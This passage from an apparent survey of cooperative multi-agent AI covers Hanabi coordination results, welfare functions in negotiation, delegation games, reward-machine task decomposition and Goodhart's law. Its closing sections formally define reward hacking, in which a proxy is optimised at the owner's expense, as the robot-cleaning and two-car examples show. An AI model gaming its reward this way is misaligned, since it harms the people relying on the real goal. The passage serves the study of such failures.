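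Hu and colleagues then tested their method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players build five coloured stacks in numerical order, for at most 25 points, and three wrong plays end the game. A player can spend a hint to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so the method used colour swaps as its symmetries. The researchers trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the neural network and the random starting point. SAD is the learning algorithm they built on, and the "extra task" is predicting whether a card is playable.

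| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with the extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores barely distinguish the four methods, but their cross-play scores differ by almost 20 points out of 25. For example, one SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while a SAD agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

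Some codes survived colour shuffling. For example, the worst partner among the agents trained with SAD and Other-Play used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours can't disrupt this convention because the hint means the same thing whatever its colour.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. The sample is small, but the players did not know how either agent had been trained, and the researchers used each deck once with each agent.

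Treutlein and colleagues found that the Other-Play score can itself have several incompatible maxima. Consider a two-round game in which two players choose between two identical levers, see what happened, and choose again, scoring a point each time they match. If they match in the first round, "stay with the lever we both pulled" guarantees a second point if both follow it, and so does "switch to the other one". Relabelling the levers changes neither rule, but a player who stays won't match a player who switches in the second round. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that this kind of tie explains some of the 8-point gap that Other-Play left in Hanabi.

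Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a rule for breaking such ties consistently, and proved that the result is optimal for a formal version of the original problem. But the research was meant to achieve coordination without arbitrary tie-breaking. They concluded that the formal problem did not capture this aim, and proposed a looser one in which developers may share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds.

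### Compatible with whom?

Forkel and colleagues later removed most of the Hanabi gap without telling the agents about any symmetries. They raised the *entropy bonus*, a part of the training signal that rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. They proved, for an idealised form of learning, that a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy, one that treats symmetric options alike. After training, the agent can drop the randomness and always take its most likely action. In some games, however, a bonus that large ruins the agents' play.

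Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether cross-play scores also hold up when agents are programmed differently. They compared eleven competent implementations of Other-Play for the card game Yokai, which differed in details such as the network and the learning schedule. Agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different ones averaged 4.85. The result is reassuring for developers who have agreed on a method, but it covers only one method and one game.

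Whether agents can coordinate with humans, or with partners that use a different method, is a separate question. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides Hanabi bots that imitate human play, based on more than 100,000 games. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) pairs several kinds of agent with these bots and with another bot that follows conventions a community of human players wrote down. In the paper's own method, a language model writes the agent's policy as a program, and tests and revises it for up to two hours.

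| Agent | With itself | With other runs of its method | With bots trained on human games | With the bot using written conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play, high entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
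| Neural network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The entropy bonus made separate training runs almost perfectly compatible, but they played no better with the human-like bots. So cross-play between runs of one method is also an underspecified criterion if the designer cares about human partners. Writing the conventions down helped far more with the bot that follows them. In the last row, which combines the two approaches, the network trains by self-play with a penalty for departing from the moves of a program that encodes the conventions.

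Language models have associations that a freshly trained network lacks, and these can mislead them. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Both players gain 10 for a right guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without penalty, or give up 5 to remove the wall that hides the animal. Without an agreed code, removing the wall is the best plan and scores 5. But Gemini 3 Pro treated switching the light on as the natural signal for "cat", and GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for "dog". Sorting the words alphabetically doesn't settle the code, since *cat* comes before *dog* in English, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

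Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a short text advising against arbitrary conventions, and the models consistently removed the wall. But in games where players have to form a convention as they go, the same text made the models fall back on the safe option.

Those were older models, and the ones that wrote programs did so in a single attempt. The newer models in Chirra and colleagues' study had time to revise and did much better on Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which some kitchens require partners to work out a convention during play. In one such kitchen, ordinary self-play agents scored 194 with their own partners (self-play) and −30 with strangers (cross-play), while programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 and 218. The researchers let the models test their programs only in self-play but told them to aim for unfamiliar partners. When told to maximise the self-play score instead,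 the more capable models got higher self-play scores but also a wider gap between self-play and cross-play, so the choice of criterion mattered more for them.

### Three fair ways to share

Agents that share a score at least agree on which outcomes they want. Suppose instead that two firms, A and B, each have an agent negotiating over a warehouse. There are three possible agreements, and neither firm gets anything if the agents fail to agree.

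| Agreement | Firm A | Firm B | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| Second | 6 | 4 | 10 | **24** | 4 |
| Third | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | **4.5** |

All three agreements are Pareto efficient, so requiring efficiency does not determine which one to choose. The *utilitarian* welfare function adds the payoffs and ranks the first agreement highest. The *Nash* welfare function multiplies the two firms' gains over what they would get without an agreement, and ranks the second highest. The *egalitarian* function compares agreements by the smaller of the two gains, and ranks the third highest. Each function is *impartial*, meaning that its ranking would stay the same if the firms changed places.

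The choice among these criteria is more than a matter of taste, because the sum and the minimum depend on the units in which each firm reports its payoffs. If firm B uses units half the size, all its numbers double, and the second agreement then has both the largest sum (14) and the largest minimum (6). The product still favours the second agreement, because doubling firm B's payoffs doubles every product. But the product depends on what each firm would get if the talks failed. If firm B could earn 3 elsewhere, the product of the firms' gains would favour the third agreement (4.5 × 1.5 = 6.75) over the second (6 × 1 = 6).

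Choosing the agreement with the largest sum can also make one firm worse off when an agreement improves for the other. If the first agreement had paid (7, 1), the second would have had the largest sum. Raising firm A's payoff from 7 to 10 moves the choice to the first agreement and cuts firm B's payoff from 4 to 1. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) objects that a sum gives too much influence to small groups with very strong opinions, and that comparing utilities between groups is hard to justify.

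*GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models on game-theoretic scenarios, found that the three functions largely agree on its games, and it mainly reports the sum. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, all three rank mutual cooperation highest. The choice of function begins to matter in games with several cooperative outcomes that favour different parties.

### Cooperative agents that fail together

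*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies independently trained agents that follow different welfare functions, a situation it calls *normative disagreement*. Its simplest example is an unequal version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert.

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
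|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The sum of the payoffs is highest when both players go to hear Bach, but the minimum payoff is highest when both go to hear Stravinsky. Tossing a coin that both can see gives the highest product of expected payoffs, 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. If player 1 maximises the minimum and player 2 maximises the sum, player 1 goes to hear Stravinsky, player 2 goes to hear Bach, and both get nothing. Selfishness cannot explain this result, because each has chosen the concert that the other prefers.

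For a harder test, the researchers built a game in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. The players can take a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can take a "disagreement coin". Always taking cooperation coins gives the largest total payoff. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the disadvantaged player can also take some disagreement coins.

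The agents used a version of Tit-for-Tat. Each learned one policy for maximising its welfare function together with a partner and another for punishing a partner that defected. Stastny and colleagues scored every pairing from 0, for a complete breakdown, to 1, for the best possible result under at least one of the two welfare functions, so a pair could score 1 without satisfying both.

| | Second agent: sum | Second agent: equality | Second agent: either |
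|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent: equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent: either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with the same welfare function did well together. In one of the two mixed pairings, cooperation fell to 0.12. Stastny and colleagues saw agents classify a partner's moves as defection and punish them, although the partner was pursuing an impartial welfare function of its own. The reverse pairing scored 0.92, so different principles do not always clash. The score was probably high because the favoured player was ready to tolerate disagreement coins that its partner never tried to take. Separately trained agents cooperated without difficulty in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome.

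The proposed remedy is a *norm-adaptive* agent, the "either" in the table, which accepts more than one welfare function. Before punishing its partner, it checks whether the partner is following another function it accepts. If so, it redraws at random from the functions it accepts. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. Making one agent in the worst pairing adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was adaptive. In the concert game, coordination broke down only when the two agents accepted no function in common.

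A flexible agent can be exploited. If player 2's agent will accept either concert, player 1's principal does best to send an agent that insists on Bach, and gets a payoff of 4. Likewise, if player 1's agent is flexible, player 2's principal does best to send one that insists on Stravinsky. If both principals reason this way, both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off between robustness and exploitability is fundamental, and that no cleverer version of their algorithm will remove it. Their experiments also assume that each agent knows the other's payoffs, but firms in a real negotiation often have reasons to hide theirs.

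### Leaving it to the parties

Perhaps designers should not try to close every gap. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares instructions given to machines with contracts between people, which are usually incomplete and may have to be. Culture and law supply the missing terms, so a delivery contract need not mention that the driver should make way for an ambulance. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a complete contract for AI systems as practically impossible, because nobody can list every situation in advance. A gap may be an advantage, since the parties will know things when they act that the designer did not. Hayler and colleagues' advice against arbitrary conventions held their models back in some games, which illustrates the danger of deciding too much beforehand.

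Leaving a question open works best when the parties want the same thing and can tolerate a few failures. Treutlein and colleagues describe a method by Craig Boutilier in which agents choose at random among the best options until they happen to coordinate, and then repeat what worked. The two cars that share a team reward could use this method if they drive every day. If each tosses a coin to pick a road, they take different roads with probability one half, so on average they fail for one day before they succeed. They score an average of 1.5 on a failed day instead of 4, so they can expect to lose 2.5 points out of the 1,460 they would score in a perfect year. Cars that make only one journey have no later days to make up the loss, and a crash could prevent any later journeys.

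Conflicting interests make this harder, but a fair procedure can still help. In the usual version of Bach or Stravinsky, the payoffs are (3, 2) for one concert and (2, 3) for the other. Stastny and colleagues point out that tossing a coin both players can see is then optimal under all impartial welfare functions, so the players can agree on the toss even though they prefer different concerts. In the unequal version, the coin toss is only one of three defensible answers, so the players need something else they both accept, such as a law, a custom or at least one welfare function.

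Agents can also negotiate, but reaching an agreement is weak evidence that the agreement is good. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) had language models bargain as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. The models reached agreements easily but had trouble finding ones that were both efficient and fair. Counting completed deals would not have shown this problem.

The designer also has to decide what happens if the parties never agree, and that choice can determine the outcome in advance. Suppose the two firms receive the third agreement, 4.5 each, whenever their talks fail. Firm B would get less from either of the other agreements, so it can refuse both and wait for the default. The designer has then chosen the egalitarian outcome, even if the default was meant to be neutral.

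## Why can every agent meet its own criterion while the whole fails?

An agent usually observes only its own surroundings, and in a complicated system nobody can work backwards from the joint result to the right action for each agent. After setting a goal for the whole system, designers therefore write a separate criterion for each agent. They rely on the system achieving its goal if every agent meets its criterion.

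Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, express this substitution as a formula:

F* ⊢ F̂(M | π₁ ⊗ … ⊗ πₙ) = F̂₁(M | π₁) ∧ … ∧ F̂ₙ(M | πₙ)

F* is the specification the designer has in mind for the whole system. M is the model of the task the designer builds for the agents, including their rewards and observations. πᵢ is agent i's policy, ⊗ means running the policies together, ∧ means "and", and the hats mark approximations. In words, the designer replaces F* with a list of local specifications and treats the system as correct if every agent meets its own.

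The designer introduces the first approximation by splitting F* into local specifications. Training introduces the second, because a learned policy usually meets its specification only most of the time. Better training reduces only the second approximation. Altmann and colleagues call behaviour *emergence* when it satisfies all the local specifications but violates F*. Each term on the right of the formula contains a single policy, so an agent can satisfy its own specification without interacting with the other agents.

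### A doorway and an arc of coins

Altmann and colleagues built two small grid worlds to show the effect. In both, an agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a target. The researchers prepared each agent alone and then put two together, as might happen with machines from different vendors. Some agents were planners that computed a short route through the targets. The others learned by trial and error, observing only their own position and their nearest target's.

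In the first world, two rooms share one door, and each agent has to reach a target in the opposite room. Both start at the same distance from the door and take the shortest path, so they arrive together and neither can get through. The run ends after 30 steps with neither agent at its target, though either would have reached it alone.

In the second world, the agents must collect coins laid out along a quarter circle. One agent starts equally far from the coins at the two ends. If it chooses the end nearer to its partner, the partner gets there first, takes the coin and moves on to the next. The first agent follows and never collects anything. In one layout, the partner needed 20 steps to collect all the coins by itself.

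The researchers fixed both problems without giving the agents a global plan. For the planners, they changed the penalty for each step. In the coin world, it became 0.55 + 0.05y points, where y is the agent's vertical position. This broke the tie and sent the agents to different ends. For the learners, they changed the observations. A coin behind another agent now counted as further away, and in the two rooms, one agent had an extra target to visit first, which delayed it by two steps.

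In 15 of 20 random coin layouts, both kinds of agent had shown the chasing behaviour, and the changes saved at least four steps on average. In the two rooms, the learners now finished in 13 steps on average and the planners in 16.8. But the researchers designed each repair after seeing the failure it was meant to fix, and the coin repair for the learners can still fail if two paths cross only just before a coin. A better local criterion also need not be a more literal copy of the global one. The designer cares equally about every step, yet the planners work together better under the new penalties, which are higher for some steps than for others.

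Testing the agents together would have exposed the blocked doorway, but not the problem with the two cars that both take the Autobahn. If each car's criterion is to maximise its own payoff given the traffic, both cars pass even when tested together, although their average payoff is 3 instead of 4.

### Four ways for delegation to fall short

Sourbut and colleagues study such losses in *delegation games*, in which each principal hands all decisions to one agent. The agents' payoffs determine how they play, but the principals' payoffs determine how good the result is. In the original example, the two passengers value the four outcomes differently from their cars. Passenger 1's payoff comes first:

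| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

Passenger 1 most wants the beachfront road to herself, but her car's highest-ranked outcome is having the Autobahn to itself. Passenger 2's preferences nearly match those of car 2.

To compare two sets of payoffs, we first have to remove differences that don't affect preferences. Doubling all of an agent's payoffs, or adding 10 to each, changes none of its choices. Sourbut and colleagues therefore shift and rescale every set of payoffs to a standard form. In their worked example, the midpoint between a player's best and worst payoffs becomes 0 and the largest distance from it becomes 1. They then define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

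- *Individual alignment* (IA) is 1 minus half the distance between the standardised payoffs of an agent and its principal. It is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite. Car 1 scores 1/3 and car 2 scores 5/6.
- *Individual capability* (IC) describes how well an agent replies to what the others are doing. An agent with a capability of 0.9 gets at least 90 per cent of the way from its worst available payoff to its best.
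- *Collective alignment* (CA) compares each agent's standardised payoffs with those of the group as a whole, giving more weight to agents with larger payoffs. It is 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences. The cars score 1/3.
- *Collective capability* (CC) is the share of the loss from selfish play that the agents manage to avoid, whether by communication, commitments, norms or some other means. Two cars that always crowd the Autobahn score 0, and two that always split up score 1.

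The alignment measures depend on the payoffs, and the capability measures depend on how the agents play. Any combination of scores on the four measures is therefore possible, so a high score on one is not evidence of a high score on another.

### How much the principals can lose

The principals' loss is the difference between the best average payoff they could have had, ŵ*, and the one they get, ŵ. Sourbut and colleagues prove that

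ŵ* − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The first term is the loss from agents whose objectives differ from their principals'. It adds up each agent's misalignment, weighted by m̂ᵢ, the size of its principal's payoffs. K is a constant that depends on the distance measure used for payoffs, and it equals 1 in the worked example.

The square brackets contain the agents' own losses. w₀ is the agents' average payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium, and w_ε is their worst possible average when they reply to one another imperfectly. The difference between the two is the loss from individual mistakes. The last term in the brackets is the loss from failing to cooperate. It equals the gap between the agents' best possible average, w*, and w₀, multiplied by the share of that gap they fail to close. The factor r* converts the agents' units into the principals'.

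The remainder R can arise when the ratio of an agent's payoff scale to its principal's is larger for some agents than for others. With a suitable r*, R disappears if this ratio is the same for every agent or if all the agents have the same preferences.

The next table applies the formula to two cars on the crowded Autobahn. The passengers have the same payoffs as their cars in the first column of numbers, and the payoffs given above in the second.

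| | Passengers agree with their cars | Passengers have their own tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agents | 0 | 2.33 |
| Individual mistakes | 0 | 0 |
| Failure to cooperate | 1 | 0.67 |
| Remainder | 0 | 0.67 |
| **Upper bound on the loss** | **1** | **3.67** |
| **Actual loss** | **1** | **2.5** |

When the passengers agree with their cars, each principal has perfect control of a perfectly rational agent, but the principals still lose 1 point on average, entirely because of the failure to cooperate. When the passengers want something different from their cars, the formula overstates the loss because it has to cover the worst case.

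Collective alignment has its own, shorter bound. It limits the gap between the best average the agents can achieve and the ideal in which everyone gets their favourite outcome at once:

w₊ − w* ≤ K · (Σmᵢ/n) · (1 − CA),

where w₊ is the ideal average and mᵢ is the size of agent i's payoffs, which is 3 for each car. The right-hand side is 3 × 2/3 = 2, exactly the gap between the cars' ideal of 6 and their achievable 4.

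The loss under perfect control can be much larger than it is for the cars. Sourbut and colleagues construct a prisoner's dilemma with only one equilibrium, in which the principals lose almost the entire difference between the best and worst conceivable welfare. The Traveller's Dilemma shows that giving the agents similar preferences doesn't necessarily help. In the usual version, two travellers each name a price from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower price, but if the prices differ, whoever named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, so their preferences are nearly the same. But each gains by naming 1 less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. In a version of this game, as the number of prices grows, collective alignment approaches 1 while the loss approaches the entire difference between the best and worst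 welfare.

Small mistakes can also lead to large losses. A single agent that gets 95 per cent of the way from its worst result to its best loses only 5 per cent of the range. But several agents that each reply almost optimally to the others can get stuck where even the best reply achieves very little. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any imperfection, however slight, there is a game in which this happens even though perfectly rational agents would have reached the ideal outcome.

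### Perfect agents with the wrong scale

If every agent has exactly its principal's preferences, makes no mistakes and cooperates perfectly, the result is Pareto efficient for the principals but may not maximize welfare.

In the two firms' negotiation over a warehouse, the first agreement, worth (10, 1), had the largest total, but doubling firm B's payoffs gave the second agreement, worth (6, 4), the largest total. Suppose firm B's agent doubles its firm's points in this way and firm A's agent does not. Each agent still ranks all agreements, and all gambles between agreements, exactly as its firm does, so individual alignment is perfect. But the agents cooperate on the second agreement, even though the first would have given the firms a higher total by their own points.

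The problem disappears if every agent's payoffs are the same multiple of its principal's. That condition is hard to check, because an agent's choices on its own behalf reveal its preferences but not their scale. For software, it may not even be clear what a scale of wellbeing would mean. Sourbut and colleagues suggest that the scales can instead come from how the agents make trade-offs, for example through explicit instructions or the exchange rates between goods. Whoever sets those terms is choosing, perhaps without noticing, how much each principal counts. In the warehouse, giving firm B's points double weight produces a deal many people would call fairer, but nobody decided on it.

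### Measuring the four quantities

Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. They held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, using 25 games for each setting. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in such small games. The same pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the bounds became looser. Because the payoffs were random, the results are better evidence for the mathematics than for how real systems behave.

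A user of real agents would also have to estimate the measures from records of what happened. Alignment is relatively easy to estimate if the records include the payoffs of both principals and agents, because the user can compare those payoffs across the outcomes that occurred. Capability is much harder to estimate because it requires comparing an outcome with alternatives that may never have occurred. Records of agents acting together also don't show how well each would do alone, or vice versa.

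Even with records of both kinds and no negative payoffs, the researchers' method gives only upper limits. The limit on collective capability is the lowest average payoff on record divided by the highest. Two rational cars with no collective capability may still split up by luck on some days, so their records can include averages of both 3 and 4. The method then gives a limit of 3/4, although their true collective capability is 0.

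The bound also assumes that principals instruct their agents sincerely, but a principal may do better by misreporting what it wants to its own agent. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) shows that the most a principal can gain this way is the gap between what its agent achieves when told the truth and the best result that some other report would have produced. In 58 per cent of 60,000 random games, that gap was smaller than the agent's shortfall from the best possible play. A principal therefore has no reason to lie to a mediocre agent if no other instruction would make the agent do better.

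### Splitting a task so that the parts add up

For some team tasks, a program can check before training whether the local criteria add up to the global one. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents the method. A *reward machine* is a diagram of the stages of a task. It specifies a finite set of stages, the starting stage, a list of events, which event leads from one stage to another, and the reward for each move. The paper uses machines that give a reward of 1 when the team reaches the final stage and 0 before that.

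One of their tasks involves three agents, three buttons and a goal. Agent 1 presses a yellow button, which lets agent 2 reach a green one. The green button lets agent 3 join agent 2 at a red button, and both must stand on it before agent 1 can reach the goal. The team's reward machine has eight stages.

To produce an agent's local machine, the designer lists the events the agent will know about, and a program removes all other events and merges the stages they connected. Agent 1 needs to know about the yellow button, the red button and the goal, but not how the other two agents get the red button pressed. Its local machine has four stages: press yellow, wait for red, go to the goal, finished. But if the designer left the yellow button off the list, agent 1's local task would no longer include pressing it, and the team could never start.

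In *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information*, Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025) give a smaller example in which the split goes wrong. During a flood, agent 1 has to close a pipe and unlock a door, in either order. Agent 2 goes through the door and switches on a generator. Switching it on before the pipe is closed is dangerous and fails the team's task. Agent 1 knows about the pipe and the door, and agent 2 knows about the door and the generator.

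| Order of events | Agent 1's task | Agent 2's task | Team's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, D, G | done | done | done |
| D, P, G | done | done | done |
| D, G, P | done | done | **failed** |

In the last row, agent 1 has closed the pipe and unlocked the door, and agent 2 has switched on the generator after the door opened. Both have done everything on their lists, but the generator ran in a flooded room.

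Such cases can't occur if the team's machine is *bisimilar* to the *parallel composition* of the local machines. The parallel composition runs the local machines side by side. A shared event has to advance every machine that lists it, and the combined task is finished when all the local tasks are. Two machines are bisimilar if each can match every move of the other, stage by stage, and they finish together. When this condition holds, a sequence of events completes the team's task if and only if every agent's view of that sequence completes its local task. The generator example fails the condition because the composition accepts D, G, P and the team's machine doesn't.

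If the test fails, Neary and colleagues suggest letting agents know about more events and checking again. Telling agent 2 when the pipe is closed would solve the generator problem, but agent 2 would then know about all three events, and its local machine would be the same as the whole team's.

The result also yields limits on the team's chance of success. If agent i completes its local task with probability Vᵢ when the team acts together, the team's probability V satisfies

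max{0, V₁ + … + Vₙ − (n − 1)} ≤ V ≤ min{V₁, …, Vₙ}.

If three agents each succeed on 95 per cent of runs, and the team needs all of them to succeed, the team succeeds on between 85 and 95 per cent of runs. The minimum falls to 50 per cent with ten such agents and to zero with twenty, because the agents can fail on different runs.

### What the guarantee costs

Learning takes much less computation with the split, because each agent can train alone. When an agent would need a teammate, the training program simulates the teammate's signal, which arrives with a fixed probability. In a task where two agents meet before going to separate goals, this method learned more than ten times faster than a central controller, although a competing method that divides tasks into a hierarchy did slightly better. With ten agents, the competing methods did not learn the task in the time allowed. The researchers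 did not try the central controller on the three-agent buttons task because it would have had to store about two billion values.

In return, the designer must write the whole task as a machine and choose each agent's events, and the agents must confirm shared events with one another while they work. The theory also assumes that an agent's movements depend only on its own position and action, so it does not cover the two agents stuck in Altmann and colleagues' doorway. A success rate from solo training is not the Vᵢ in the formula, because real teammates may be slower than simulated ones or never send the signal.

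Corazza and colleagues later relaxed some of these requirements by adding knowledge about which sequences of events can happen. In their version of the flood, a one-way ramp prevents agent 1 from returning to the pipe after it unlocks the door, so the troublesome order D, G, P is impossible. If agent 1 unlocks the door first, it can never complete its own task, and the local results again agree with the team's. They prove that the same limits on team success hold if the machines match on every sequence the added knowledge allows. The proof depends on an expert describing the environment correctly, so an unnoticed way back up the ramp would invalidate it.

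*Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) aims to learn the split instead of having a person choose the events. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* (2024) points out that when agents depend heavily on one another, each local machine can become almost as large as the team's, as agent 2's does in the flood. It proposes arranging the machines in a hierarchy.

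In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (November 2026), Klukas and Neary removed the need to search for a valid split. Their method treats each occurrence of an event as a separate job, so pressing a yellow plate at the start of a task and pressing it again later are two different jobs. Each job gets a machine with only three stages: the job may be needed later, is available now, or can no longer be needed. They prove that these small machines always combine into the original task if the task has a single final stage that the team can reach from every other stage.

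Each job comes with a *contract*, which specifies a time limit, a required probability of success and what happens next. Any agent that satisfies the contract can do the job. The training program assigns jobs, trains the agents, measures how often they succeed and reassigns the jobs if necessary. In a maze where a chess king, rook and knight press plates to open gates, the program first gave the king a plate that it pressed in only 1 per cent of trials. The program then switched the team to a different route and gave the knight two of the six jobs there. At the end of training, the success rates for those six jobs multiplied to about 96 per cent.

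On three other tasks, with five training runs each, the teams succeeded in every final test. In timing trials, comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. The success rates are estimates from trial runs, so they do not guarantee performance from the worst starting position. The agents also do their jobs one at a time, which makes some runs longer. The theory requires that an agent waiting its turn never obstructs the others, and the chess maze meets this requirement because two pieces can stand on the same square.

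## How does gaming change when there is more than one optimiser?

Methods for splitting a team's task assume that somebody has stated the task correctly. But agents often work towards a proxy for the goal, and the harder they work, the more the gap between the two matters. An optimiser is anything that searches for higher scores, such as a learning agent or a manager choosing between suppliers. An optimiser can make its own proxy a less reliable guide to the goal, and when there are several, they can also do this to one another's proxies, by accident or on purpose.

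### Four ways to spoil a measure

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone trying to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

| Variety | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors of measurement | The robot with the best trial shift was probably lucky as well as good |
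| Extremal | Optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the old link between proxy and goal no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than those it was built for |
| Causal | Acting on the system changes the link | Windmills slow the wind that made the site attractive |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the proxy | Officials pay for dead cobras, so people breed cobras |

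Luck in the measurement does the least harm. Suppose ability and luck vary equally from robot to robot, each following a bell curve. A robot that scored 20 orders above average can then be expected to be only 10 orders better than average, which still makes it a good choice. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because no proxy is exact. The other three effects can make the result worse as the score rises.

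The cobra story, which comes from colonial India and may not be true, depends on a second party with its own aims. One optimiser is enough for the other examples, but more optimisers make them more likely. A single wind farm may be too small to affect the wind at neighbouring sites, but if fifty companies each pick the best site from the same old wind map, they can all end up with less wind than the map showed.

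### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal answer for a single decision-maker. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected totals that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The two are *hackable* if the designer permits some pair of policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward function and the true reward function are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the functions are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

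Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers below give the value of each room, in that order.

| Value to the owner | Robot's reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen alone |

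The first row is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can choose at random, the pair of reward functions becomes hackable. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and nothing else earns a reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A policy that always cleans the kitchen earns no reward but is worth 1, so the policy with the higher reward is worse for the owner.

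Skalse and colleagues prove that if the designer permits all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same total reward. If the designer permits only a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. Under it, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, although a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. A hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore defines hackability relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy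 does worse on the true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and describes it as less strict.

Skalse and colleagues' definition applies directly to a group of agents under one central planner, because the planner's choices for all of them form a single policy. When the agents choose separately, we can apply it only to one agent at a time and treat the others as part of the environment, so the result can change whenever the other agents change their policies.

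In the example of the two cars, suppose the proxy is car 1's own payoff, the goal is the average payoff, and car 2 takes the Autobahn with probability q. If car 1 switches from the beachfront to the Autobahn, its own payoff rises by 6 − 5q and the average changes by 4 − 5q. Car 1 therefore always gains by switching, but the average rises only if q is below 0.8. So while car 2 uses the Autobahn on fewer than 80 per cent of days, the proxy is unhackable, even with random choices allowed. Once car 2 uses it more often than that, anything car 1 does to raise its own payoff lowers the average, even though nobody has changed car 1's program.

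A designer might certify car 1's reward by assuming that the other car is cautious. If both cars are learning, that assumption soon fails, because each gains by using the Autobahn more. The definition also does not cover an agent that deliberately changes what another agent sees or wants.

### Small improvements that add up to a collapse

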